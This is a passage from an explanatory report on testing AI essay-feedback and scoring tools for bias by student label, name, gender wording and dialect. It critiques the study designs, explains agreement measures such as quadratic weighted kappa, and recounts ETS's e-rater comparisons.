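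These quotations are the researchers' illustrations, and a list of distinctive words doesn't show how common such remarks are. A word can make the list by appearing slightly more often in many comments or very often in a few. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, argues that a teacher who leads with encouragement does so because she knows the student, whereas models apply their patterns to every student who shares a label. The experiment shows an average shift, but researchers would need to compare feedback essay by essay to learn whether it affects nearly every student with a label or only a minority.

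### How much of the wording changed

To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues calculated the share of words in a set of comments that came from a label's list of 20, leaving out common function words and topic words. They call this share the concentration. They then estimated how much each prompt raised or lowered it, holding constant the assignment, the model, the essay's human score and the student's real characteristics.

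| Label and its word list | Share of words with no label | Change with the label, in percentage points | Change with the opposite label, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | +3.8 | not tested |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 | not tested |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.35 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.31 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.32 (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.35 (male) |
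| Low achievement | 10.6% | +2.4 | −4.3 (high achievement) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |

The English-learner label raised the share of marked words from about 5 in every 100 to about 9, a difference that is easy to miss in one student's feedback. The learning-disability label doubled the share of its marked words, and the Black label nearly tripled the share of its own, although from a very low base. The female label had a small effect. Each row uses a different word list, so a bigger number doesn't necessarily mean worse treatment.

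The White label also raised the share of Black-marked words, by 0.35 points, so mentioning any race seems to prompt some talk of identity. For a school whose tool receives every student's race, the gap of about 1.5 points between the Black and White labels is therefore more relevant than the Black label's 1.9-point rise over the baseline.

When the models are told nothing about the student, their comments read more like those for a weak student than those for a strong one. More than a tenth of the words in this baseline feedback came from the low-achievement list, and telling the models that the student exceeded standards removed about 40% of those words. The Hechinger Report quotes Tan describing the baseline feedback as rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

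The added sentence often influenced the wording of the feedback about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics or features of the essay did. This is probably the most useful number for an auditor, since it means one field in a student's record could affect the tone and focus of the comments more than the quality of her essay does.

### Problems with the inference

The researchers used the same comments to choose the marked words and to measure their concentration, which exaggerates the effects. If they had run the baseline prompt twice and treated the second run as a labeled group, some words would have been more common in the second run by chance. A list of the 20 words with the largest increases would then have shown a higher concentration in the second run, even though the prompts were identical. Monroe and colleagues warn of this kind of overfitting when word scores are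 used in a later analysis. Researchers usually avoid it by choosing the words from comments on half of the essays and measuring them in comments on the other half.

The exaggeration is probably too small to explain a 78% rise in English-learner wording, but it could account for a good part of the 0.6-point effect of the female label. The finding about the White label is more reliable. Black-marked words made the list because they were less common with the White label, so the selection works against the rise the researchers found.

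As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis separately for the two assignments, the letters to the principal and the Mars essays, and compared the lists of top words. For the achievement, motivation, English-learner and learning-disability labels, 63% to 72% of the top words were the same in both assignments. For race and sex the overlap was only 24% to 38%, or between five and eight words out of 20. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, and the themes were similar across the four models. Still, the exact effect of a racial label seems to depend on what the essay is about, so a school that runs its own test should use its own assignments.

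The researchers also varied the number of essays and found that the word lists and their themes stabilized at about 300 per prompt, which helps indicate how large a word-based audit needs to be. This stability doesn't solve the problem of selection, because the researchers didn't test the words on different essays from those used to choose them.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could identify the race and gender of imaginary people from descriptions written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They removed explicit references to race and gender, trained the classifier on 80% of the descriptions and tested it on the rest. It identified the group correctly 96% of the time for GPT-4's descriptions and 92% for GPT-3.5's. The same test on essay comments would show whether a classifier could tell from the feedback how the student had been labeled, even on essays it had never seen.

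A more basic limitation is that nobody rated the comments. Word counts don't show whether a correction was right, whether a suggestion would have improved the essay, or whether the student most needed to hear something else. They also can't fully separate extra praise from missing criticism. If a model adds three compliments and leaves its remarks on evidence unchanged, the word "evidence" still makes up a smaller share of the feedback. Tan and colleagues say that several groups received both more praise and less constructive criticism. Their results are consistent with this, but a count of critical comments per essay would be much better evidence. Croft found the same weakness in Harber's early measures.

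*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) gives an example of counting concrete recommendations, though in special-education plans rather than essay feedback. Hardy had a GPT-based planning assistant from Khan Academy write plans for a hypothetical child and varied the child's race. Small-group or one-to-one mathematics teaching from a teacher appeared in 81% of the 21 plans for a White child, 43% of the 23 for a Hispanic child and 28% of the 25 for a Black child. The samples are small and Hardy deliberately used poor inputs, but the counts make clear what teaching support the child would have gained or lost.

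### Whether anyone would give a tool these labels

Few teachers would type "The student is Black" into a feedback tool, but Tan and colleagues argue that a school's record system could pass the label on automatically. Vendors also advertise personalization.

It is less clear how much a label supplied by a student record system would change the comments. In the experiment, the label was the only fact about the student, and it came right after an instruction to address that student's needs. A record system might supply the same label as one of 30 fields, alongside reading scores and current goals. The effect could then be weaker, because the model has better information, or stronger, because several facts can point to the same stereotype. The study tested each label alone, so its results don't show which is more likely.

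The researchers also tried a subtler cue, replacing the labels with names that Americans associate with a race and a sex, such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Names associated with Black students raised the concentration of Black-marked words. Names that weren't White or weren't male modestly increased the wording linked to learning disability and low motivation. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of explicit labels, and often hard to distinguish from noise.

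Names can still affect how some models respond. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated student to test five AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Llama-3.1 8B, which the Stanford team also used, reacted less than most of the others to explicit statements about the student, but it reacted the most when the only clue was a name that suggested both gender and ethnicity. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, reacted less to names than to explicit statements. The Stanford result for names is an average over four models and could hide differences like these.

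### Whether a label changes the score

Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac ran an early counterfactual test of scores in 2023, described in *BAIS* on Punya Mishra's blog. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, economic background and school. Stating a race raised the scores, and those for "Black" and "White" students didn't differ significantly. Passages got lower scores when the student was said to have "attended an inner-city school", according to *Racist or just biased?* (2024), on the same blog. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards for prompts that mention race explicitly, but say they can't prove it. If they are right, a test that uses only explicit racial labels could make a model look fairer than it is.

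Hardy's paper gives a more striking example, but it is much weaker evidence. On May 1, 2024, Hardy asked ChatGPT to rate the spelling, grammar and punctuation of a third-grader's astronaut story from 0 to 2. The story got a 1 when the prompt described the writer as a White student and a 0 when it described the writer as a Black student. The comments also changed, from "several" errors to "numerous" ones. But Hardy ran each prompt only once, and the same prompt can produce a 1 on one run and a 0 on the next. Hardy presents the example as a demonstration and points out that a busy teacher may also generate only one response. That is a fair point about how teachers use these tools, but it doesn't show that race caused the difference. Running each prompt fifty times would have been easy and far more informative.

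*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a paper for a March 2026 conference, describes a much larger study. It used writing by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16, who had answered three questions about personal growth and social or emotional experiences. In May 2025, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored each student's combined answers out of 100 under four conditions: the text alone, the text with demographic information, the text with a rubric, and the text with both.

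Adding demographic information to the text raised scores by 2.2 points on average. The researchers call this a leniency effect and suggest that newer models (the two tested date from 2024) may overcorrect, inflating marginalized students' scores so that the scoring seems fair.

The results by group don't fit the overcorrection theory well. Scores rose significantly for White students (by 1.7 points), Hispanic students (1.8), mixed-race students (2.2), and transgender and gender-diverse students (2.2), but didn't change significantly for Black or Asian students. If the models were favoring marginalized groups, White students shouldn't have gained about as much as Hispanic students while Black students showed no clear gain. The differences in significance also don't prove that the models treated the groups differently, because a smaller group needs a bigger change to reach significance. The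 simplest explanation is that describing the student made the models a little more generous in general.

The prompts also supplied several characteristics at once, so it is hard to attribute the rise to any one of them. They included religion and economic status, which the researchers had to invent because the original data didn't record them. The proposal reports no comparison of the models' scores with human ones, so it is unclear whether the higher or the lower scores were closer to what a trained rater would have given.

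A rubric alone lowered scores by 3.0 points compared with the text alone. A rubric together with demographic information raised them by 0.5 points, which wasn't a significant difference. The researchers say that the two effects offset each other. But this also means that, once a rubric was in place, adding demographic information raised the average score by about 3.5 points, more than it did without a rubric. The two models' scores were most closely correlated when the models had only the rubric (0.76) and much less so when they had both (0.38). The rubric did not cancel out the effect of the label in this test, although Quinn's experiment with teachers might lead a school to hope that a clear rubric would.

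The students' answers were personal reflections, and 88% of the writers were assigned female at birth, so these effects may be larger or smaller for argumentative essays by a typical class.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the Stanford experiment on models released in 2026. The closest evidence, from research on other tasks, is mixed.

Zhao and colleagues give some reason to think that the problem continued in models newer than GPT-4o. They measured how consistently an AI tutor treated one group differently from another on the same question, on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means that every difference goes the same way. They regard 0.10 as large enough to matter. In physics, telling the tutor whether the student's first language was English produced an average difference of 0.21 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.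 Gender and family income generally had smaller effects. More capable tutors weren't reliably fairer. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show which students got better tutoring, and they would be above zero even if all the differences were random. Still, the large effect of first language fits with the strong effect of the English-learner label on essay comments.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, found no reliable racial or sex difference in the answers of four models with downloadable weights on six invented cases, whether the prompt stated the patient's identity or only implied it with a name. The models had to give short answers in a fixed format. The researchers say this format may have prevented a disparity from appearing, and that free text still needs testing. Essay comments are free text, so the result is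 only mildly reassuring for schools.

The audit's method is worth copying, though. It reports a noise floor, which is how much the output varies when the patient's details stay the same, and the smallest effect the test could have detected. Without the second figure, a finding of "no difference" may only mean that the test was too small. The researchers also recommend auditing each version of a system in use separately, because the models they tested were not interchangeable.

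*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested the most recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, by having them score identical documents under different filenames. A filename suggesting that a language model wrote the document lowered the scores from GPT-6.1 Sol and raised those from Anthropic's Sonnet. Four documents are too few to estimate how large such effects usually are, but the study shows that a 2026 model can react to a detail unrelated to the quality of the writing.

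Two of the paper's findings should influence how a school designs its own test. First, the effect of a filename depended partly on whether the model opened the document with a tool or received the text directly in the prompt. Pasting essays and labels into a chatbot may therefore produce different results from using a product that takes both from a school's records, so an auditor should test the product itself. Second, in a test for bias against Asian writers, the average effect across the documents was zero, but individual documents showed large effects. An auditor who looks only at the average for each group could miss students whose feedback changed a great deal.

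## Testing what the tool infers from names, wording and dialect

Even when a school keeps every label out of the prompt, the essay can contain clues about the writer. A student may sign her essay, mention that she plays on the girls' soccer team, or write "they be similar" where standard English has "they are similar". To test whether the tool reacts to such clues, an auditor changes one and leaves the rest of the essay alone. The auditor might change the name, replace "he" with "she", or put the same argument in another dialect.

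These tests are harder to interpret than tests with an added label, because the edit changes the essay itself. If the comments change after an auditor turns "cowboy" into "cowgirl", the tool may have reacted to gender, or to a sentence that no longer matches the article the class read. Someone has to confirm that the edited essay still makes the same points equally well. As with added labels, the auditor also has to rerun some unedited essays to measure random variation.

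### Swapping "he" and "she"

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind on essay comments. The researchers, from University College London and Carnegie Mellon University, picked 600 essays with gendered words from a public collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by students. They replaced male words with female ones in 300 essays and female words with male ones in the other 300, using a list of 192 word pairs such as "he" and "she". Gendered words made up only 0.84% of the text, and the researchers checked by hand that the edited essays were coherent and grammatical.

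In a second experiment, the researchers left all 600 essays unchanged and described the writer in the prompt as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. They also resubmitted 300 unchanged essays to measure random variation. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 wrote the comments.

To compare comments, the researchers used an OpenAI program that turns any text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the cosine distance between two texts depends on the angle between their arrows:

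distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles.

The researchers also measured Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and took the matching results as a sign of robustness. But this second measure adds almost no evidence, because OpenAI's embeddings all have a length of 1, which makes the Euclidean distance between two texts the square root of twice their cosine distance.

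A permutation test then shows whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. The researchers calculated the average distance between the comments on the original essays and those on the edited ones. They then pooled the comments, split them at random into two new groups and recalculated the average, repeating this 5,000 times. If the edits made no difference, the real average should look like a typical average from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits whose average is at least as far from the mean of all the splits as the real average is.

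The table gives the effect sizes for cosine distance. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | Stated sex (John or Emily) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
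| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

Changing male words to female ones shifted the comments of all six models by a similar, fairly small amount. The reverse swap had no clear effect on any of them. Stating the student's sex affected the comments of only three models, but the effect on Llama-3 8B was large.

Random variation doesn't explain the male-to-female result. The real average differed from the shuffled one by at most 0.0003 in the reruns of unchanged essays, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0107 after the male-to-female swap. Some of the paper's statistics look wrong, though. The rerun effect sizes for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini are −2.28 and −1.81 in its table but below 0.02 in its text.

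The shuffled averages are also puzzling, because the shuffling the paper describes should mostly pair comments on different essays, which should be much less alike than two sets of comments on the same essay. Yet in the GPT-5 mini reruns the real and shuffled averages were almost identical (0.1610 and 0.1612). The figures would make more sense if the researchers had averaged the distances between every comment in one pile and every comment in the other. That would still test whether the two piles differ, but it would not compare each essay with its own edited version.

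### What else could have shifted the comments

Du and colleagues connect the one-way result with earlier findings that language models treat men and women asymmetrically. A simpler possible explanation is that the two swaps used different essays. Some essays with male words were about the Seagoing Cowboys, a historical program the students had read about, and the swap changed its name to "Seagoing Cowgirls", which a model may treat as strange or mistaken. An essay with female words might instead describe an imaginary woman who is late for work, and changing her to a man introduces no factual error. The researchers could have separated the effect of gender from that of subject matter by writing a male and a female version of every essay.

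Comments also quote the essays. After the swap, a comment from GPT-4o mini to one student read, "I can see that you're passionate about the Seagoing Cowgirls". The word "Cowgirls" would have moved the embedding even if the advice had stayed the same. Quotation should affect both swaps, so it can't explain the one-way result unless the altered words were more prominent in the essays with male words. An auditor can correct for this by replacing every name and gendered word in the comments with a neutral placeholder before measuring the distance.

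Most of the altered words also described people in the essay, whose gender may differ from the writer's, as when a boy writes about his mother. The swap therefore tests whether feedback depends on the gender of the people described. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the tool treats girls and boys differently.

Another problem with the experiment with stated sex is that John and Emily differed in name, pronoun and type of school. A model might associate single-sex schools with selective or private education, and the 2023 tests of ChatGPT 3.5 suggest that the type of school can affect how a model judges writing. The comments may also have repeated the student's name. If that were the main difference between them, the gaps between the three students would be roughly equal. For GPT-4o mini, the effect was 0.56 between John and Alex, 0.68 between Emily and Alex, and 0.62 between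 John and Emily. To find the cause, the researchers would have to vary the name, pronoun and school separately.

Embedding distance also can't show which student got better feedback. To find out what had changed, Du and colleagues read comments from GPT-4o mini and Llama-3 8B and counted certain kinds of words in a sample of 50. Comments written in response to female cues were more conversational. In Llama's comments, words such as "you" and "your" rose from 8.5 to 15.8 per 100 words when the cues changed from male to female.

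The researchers also report that GPT-4o mini gave boys more freedom ("You could have used...") and girls more orders ("Avoid overly complex sentences"). Their counts provide little support for this. Phrases that left the choice to the student came to 28.0 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, so Emily got slightly more of them than Alex, whose sex the prompt left open. The examples came from the comments that differed most between groups, which are unlikely to be typical.

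### Changing only the name

Names are the easiest clue to test and to remove. When the Stanford team tested names alone, they found weaker and less consistent effects than with explicit labels. Zhao and colleagues tested tutoring in mathematics and science, not essay feedback, but their design is useful. They compared names that differed only in gender, only in ethnicity, or in both. Differing in both usually had the largest effect, so a test that compares only Emily with John could miss a reaction to Lakisha or Juan.

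The effect of names also varied by school subject. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, it averaged about 0.14 for teaching quality in physics and about 0.07 in mathematics and chemistry. This is a reason to test how an essay tool responds to names on several assignments.

In some tests, names have made no reliable difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who had models judge applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Switching between rating and ranking the applications mattered about as much as changing the names. An auditor should therefore ask for comments or scores in the form the school's product uses, since ranking 20 essays may give different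 results.

### Asking the model to guess

An essay may reveal something about its writer even without a name. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether the writers of 5,592 essays were male or female and whether they were native English speakers. The essays covered six topics and came from the PERSUADE collection. GPT-4o could answer "uncertain" to either question. In a separate session, it scored the same essays from 1 to 6. The researchers repeated each task five times with differently worded prompts, then took the majority guess and the average score.

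Most of the essays gave GPT-4o too little information to guess the writer's sex. It guessed for only about 8% of them, and was right about 92% of the time when it did. An essay can state the writer's sex outright, with a phrase such as "as a girl", so these results don't show that the model can recognize sex from style alone.

GPT-4o guessed the language background of almost every writer and was right about 82% of the time. A program that always answered "native" would have done better, because about 90% of the writers were in the native group. The clearest evidence that GPT-4o picked up information about language background, at least on one topic, comes from the 1,498 essays on distance learning. It was right 86% of the time on those essays, while 75% of their writers were in the native group.

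PERSUADE records whether a student is an English learner, so the "non-native" students are probably English learners. If so, a bilingual student who had left the language-support program would count as native, and GPT-4o would be marked wrong for correctly inferring that she speaks another language.

Yang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's scores with the human ones. They used a regression that estimates the average scoring error for each group, separately for writers whose background GPT-4o had and had not recognized. Adding up the coefficients for all six topics gives these averages:

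| Writer's group | GPT-4o recognized it | GPT-4o did not recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The error was smaller for native speakers when GPT-4o recognized their background, but almost twice as large for non-native speakers when it recognized theirs. The gap between the two recognized groups was about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. The measure must have a direction, because some of the regression's baseline errors are negative, but the paper doesn't say whether a positive error means that GPT-4o scored higher or lower than the human raters. A reader therefore can't tell whether recognized non-native speakers lost or gained.

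The pattern also varied by topic. It was significant for three of the six and strongest for distance learning, which supplied two-thirds of the non-native writers. It was significant in the opposite direction for mandatory extracurricular activities. Sex showed no consistent pattern overall.

GPT-4o guessed whether writers were English learners and scored their essays in separate sessions, so the experiment doesn't show that the guess affected the score. An essay with many unusual constructions is both easier to identify as a non-native speaker's and harder to score accurately, so the same features could produce both results. Researchers could test this by removing the constructions that reveal the writer's language status and scoring the essay again. A scoring model can also contain information about a writer's group without being prompted to guess it, so a tool's refusal to guess wouldn't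 prove that this information has no effect on its scores.

### Rewriting an essay in another dialect

African American English has its own grammar, in which "she busy" means she is busy now and "she be busy" means she is usually busy. A model trained on little text in the dialect may treat the second sentence as a typing error and lose part of its meaning.

A dialect test compares two versions of an essay that differ only in dialect features. A language model can write the second version quickly, but it may get the dialect wrong. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared three models' use of the dialect with interviews and tweets by people who speak it, and found substantial differences in many cases. A speaker of the dialect should therefore check each rewrite.

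Testers also need to check that a rewrite keeps the original meaning, even when an expert did the rewriting. One student in a mathematics study wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars". In African American English, the repeated negatives reinforce each other, so this means that nobody can pay more than $12. The researcher's standard English version reversed the meaning to "any one can pay more", so a model could justifiably score the two answers differently.

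Two studies outside dialect research offer ways to make rewrites more reliable. *Style over Substance?* (2026), on scientific peer review, compares native-sounding and non-native-sounding versions of papers. Its rewrites are all grammatical, and the researchers check that they keep the original content and have the intended style. *Content vs. Form* (2026) separates differences in what students argue from differences in how they express it by using several rewrites of each essay, which also reduces the influence of any one clumsy rewrite.

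A tool that treats a dialect differently may be reacting to race, low social prestige or non-standard grammar. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study that helps separate these causes. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji had ten models judge tenants, neighbors and roommates from 260 groups of sentences. Each group expressed the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, so the researchers could compare a more and a less prestigious variety that are both associated with Black speakers. A school audit could make a similar comparison using a Southern dialect common among White students, because it shares features such as double negatives with African American English.

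### What the tests of dialect and style have found

The evidence on African American English in essays comes from experiments with GPT-4, a 2023 model. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, by Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, summarizes these experiments, which co-author Jaclyn Ocumpaugh led. In an earlier study, people had penalized the dialect's grammar in an essay more heavily than they penalized bad writing. GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than people's. It reliably scored weak essays below good essays in the dialect only when the researchers reduced the randomness of its output.

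GPT-4's feedback was worse than its scores. It focused too much on sentences with dialect features and often misidentified the parts of speech it was correcting. A prompt that described the features and asked the model to treat the essay as written in the student's own voice reduced but did not eliminate these problems.

In 2025, the same team found no penalty in mathematics. They took 394 written answers from an online learning platform, each with at least one feature of African American English, and replaced only that feature with its standard form. GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4. The originals scored 0.02 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher. A single feature is therefore unlikely to lower a score by as much as 0.2 points, a difference that the researchers say could add up to half a letter grade. However, most of the "standard"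 versions still contained other dialect features or spelling mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how GPT-4o scores an answer written entirely in the dialect.

The researchers also tried telling GPT-4o to ignore the dialect. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and by 0.26 for the standardized ones. But the new prompt also dropped the requirement that a top-scoring answer include "complete explanation or justification", and an easier rubric would raise scores for both sets of answers. The only sign that the instruction helped with dialect is the extra 0.08 points for the original answers, and the researchers didn't test whether that difference was statistically significant.

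Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, compared essays directly with mathematics and programming. They wrote good answers to 20 questions in each subject, then rewrote every answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama-3.3 70B, one of the models in the Stanford study, and Qwen 2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored them from 1 to 10. The prompt told both models not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English. They did so anyway in essays:

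| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama-3.3 70B | Points lost with Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero. The one significant exception was Qwen, which took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Essays probably differ because they have no single right answer to check, while a model can mark x = 4 correct however casually the student explains it.

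But changing an essay's wording can also change its content. A casual rewrite can easily lose a qualification or make evidence vaguer, and Jadhav and colleagues had no independent readers confirm that the arguments were equally good. They also used invented answers, so the penalties might be smaller for real students' writing. Still, both models took off points for all three changes, so a school shouldn't assume that including "ignore grammar and style" in the instructions will be enough.

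One possible cause is the way developers train language models. They often use a reward model, a second program that rates draft replies so that the language model learns to write the kind people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models often gave lower ratings to texts in African American English than to matching texts in mainstream English. The reward models were also about 4% less accurate at predicting which texts people preferred in the dialect. A language model trained this way could learn to favor mainstream English, though the study didn't test essay feedback.

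Tone is another concern for written comments. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), which did not study schools, reports that speakers of less prestigious varieties of English found the model's replies to their varieties more condescending and stereotyped than its replies to standard English. GPT-3.5's replies were more stereotyped when the researchers told it to imitate the dialect, so a developer who wants more welcoming feedback should not simply have the tool copy how the student writes.

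### When a lower score for dialect is fair

If the assignment calls for formal standard English, the teacher has taught it and the rubric gives points for it, an essay with dialect forms such as "they is" should lose some of those points. Leaving them unmarked to avoid offense would deprive the student of useful criticism. A comment such as "formal written English uses 'they are' here" identifies the problem accurately without calling the student's grammar broken.

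The penalty becomes unfair when it affects points that the rubric gives for something else. "They be on the TV all night" can support a claim about advertising as well as the standard version does, so the score for evidence should not change. Dialect also should not lower the score of a mathematics answer graded only for its reasoning, or of a story in which a character speaks in dialect. By this standard, the penalties that Jadhav and colleagues found are unfair if the essays' content was unchanged, because the prompt had ruled out taking off points for style.

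A single overall score makes it hard to tell a fair penalty from an unfair one, so an auditor should have the tool score each part of the rubric separately. Suppose the standard version of an essay gets 5 out of 6 for both evidence and language. If the dialect version gets 5 for evidence and 3 for language, the tool has limited the penalty to the language score, where it belongs. If it also gets 3 for evidence, the tool has marked down the argument because of its grammar.

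The auditor should also check the size of the language penalty by comparing the dialect version with a third version of the essay, written in standard English but with an equal number of ordinary mistakes, such as run-on sentences. If the third version gets 4 for language and the dialect version gets 3, the tool penalizes dialect more than other departures from standard English, and the school should ask whether the rubric justifies that.

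The equivalent check for comments is to count how many are about grammar and how many are about the argument. A tool can give both versions the same score for evidence but still use eight of its ten comments on the dialect version to correct verbs. One comment that explains the pattern and points to two examples would teach the same rule and leave room for comments on the argument.

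## Comparing automated scores with human scores across groups

To learn how a tool handles ordinary student essays, researchers have it score thousands of unedited essays, compare its scores with those of trained human raters, and check whether the two differ more for some groups than for others. Tests that edit an essay can't show this because they isolate one clue at a time, while in ordinary essays spelling, length, vocabulary and argument all vary together.

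Testing companies were comparing automated scores with human scores across groups before large language models existed, so scores have a much longer record of fairness testing than comments do. That record also matters to a school that mainly wants comments, because many tools score an essay before commenting on it, and a low score for evidence may determine what the comments are about.

Human scores are an imperfect standard because raters can share a bias, and even well-trained raters often disagree. A comparison can therefore show that software treated a group worse than the raters did, but it cannot show that the raters were right.

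### How to measure agreement

Quadratic weighted kappa measures how closely two raters agree across a set of essays. It uses the squared difference between the two scores for each essay, so a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. It then compares the average squared difference with the average that would result from pairing the same scores at random:

kappa = 1 − (average of (M − H)²) / (s_M² + s_H² + (mean M − mean H)²)

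M is the machine's score for an essay, H is the human score, and s_M and s_H are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. The denominator is the average squared difference if machine and human scores were paired at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, human raters give four essays scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the software gives them 2, 3, 3 and 4. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives an average squared difference of 2, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

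The standardized mean difference shows whether the software is more generous or harsher than the raters overall:

difference = (mean M − mean H) / √[(s_M² + s_H²) / 2]

A positive value means the software scored higher, though some researchers subtract the other way round. In the example, the software averages 3.0 and the raters 3.5, so the difference is about −0.5.

The usual limits are a kappa of at least 0.7 and a standardized mean difference of at most 0.15 in either direction, which Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) describe in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* as widely accepted in the testing industry. The software in the example meets the limit for kappa but far exceeds the one for mean difference, because it ranks the essays sensibly but scores them too low. A vendor that reports only kappa could be hiding this kind of problem.

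Both measures can mislead when an auditor calculates them separately for each group. Kappa depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the average squared error is 0.4 in two groups, and the software and the raters agree on each group's average. If both sets of scores have a variance of 1.2 in the first group, kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.4, or 0.83. If the variance is 0.6 in the second group, kappa is 0.67, which is below the limit, even though the software's errors are no larger.

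The standardized mean difference can be misleading when software compresses scores, pulling them toward the middle. Suppose human raters give one group an average of 4 and another an average of 2, and the software halves every essay's distance from 3. The groups then average 3.5 and 2.5. The software appears biased against the stronger group and in favor of the weaker one, although it gives the same score to any two essays that human raters scored the same.

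Zhang and colleagues therefore put both sets of scores on a common scale before comparing groups. They subtract the overall average from each score and divide by the overall standard deviation, separately for human and machine scores. They then apply a stricter limit of 0.1 to the remaining difference between human and machine scores within each group.

Score matching is another way to handle compression. The researcher compares the automated scores of girls and boys whose essays received a 3 from human raters, does the same at every other human score, and combines the results. Compression then affects both sides of each comparison equally. Matching also adjusts for differences in the groups' average human scores, but it introduces a statistical problem.

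### The e-rater studies

Much of the early evidence comes from ETS, which tested its e-rater engine on its own exams. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared human and e-rater scores by sex, ethnicity and country in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*. Their 2014 chapter of the same name, on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, reports that average human and e-rater scores were almost identical for most groups.

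Essays from mainland China were the notable exception, getting much higher scores from e-rater than from people. This puzzled the researchers because they saw no such gap for other Asian countries, or even for Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China. On the TOEFL, ETS's test of English as a foreign language, the gap appeared for more places. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater tended to inflate the scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

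A shared first language can't explain why the GRE gap appeared for mainland China but not Taiwan. One explanation from ETS, quoted in TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*, is that coaching schools in mainland China have students memorize long passages to reproduce in the exam. Human raters may give such an essay a low score if they recognize the passage as somewhat off topic, while e-rater gives it a high score because the text is grammatical and well organized. If this is right, e-rater was overscoring essays that used a test-taking strategy common in mainland China.

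In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) looked for the causes of group differences on the version of the GRE used before 2012. They combined statistical analysis with a human review of the essays. Human raters appeared to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up all its features with fixed weights. For example, a rater might decide that an essay that never takes a position can't get more than a 3, however elegant the writing. In a weighted sum, long words and clean grammar can make up for the missing position. Human and automated scores will therefore differ for any group whose essays more often combine strong language with a weak argument, or the reverse, even if group membership itself affects neither score.

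According to Ramineni and Williamson, the gaps did not harm test takers because ETS used e-rater only as a check. The human score counted, and e-rater's score was used only to flag large disagreements. Bridgeman and colleagues also saw their results as a reason to prefer such a check to averaging the two scores. Students don't have this protection when a classroom tool shows them its score directly.

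### Software trained on scored essays

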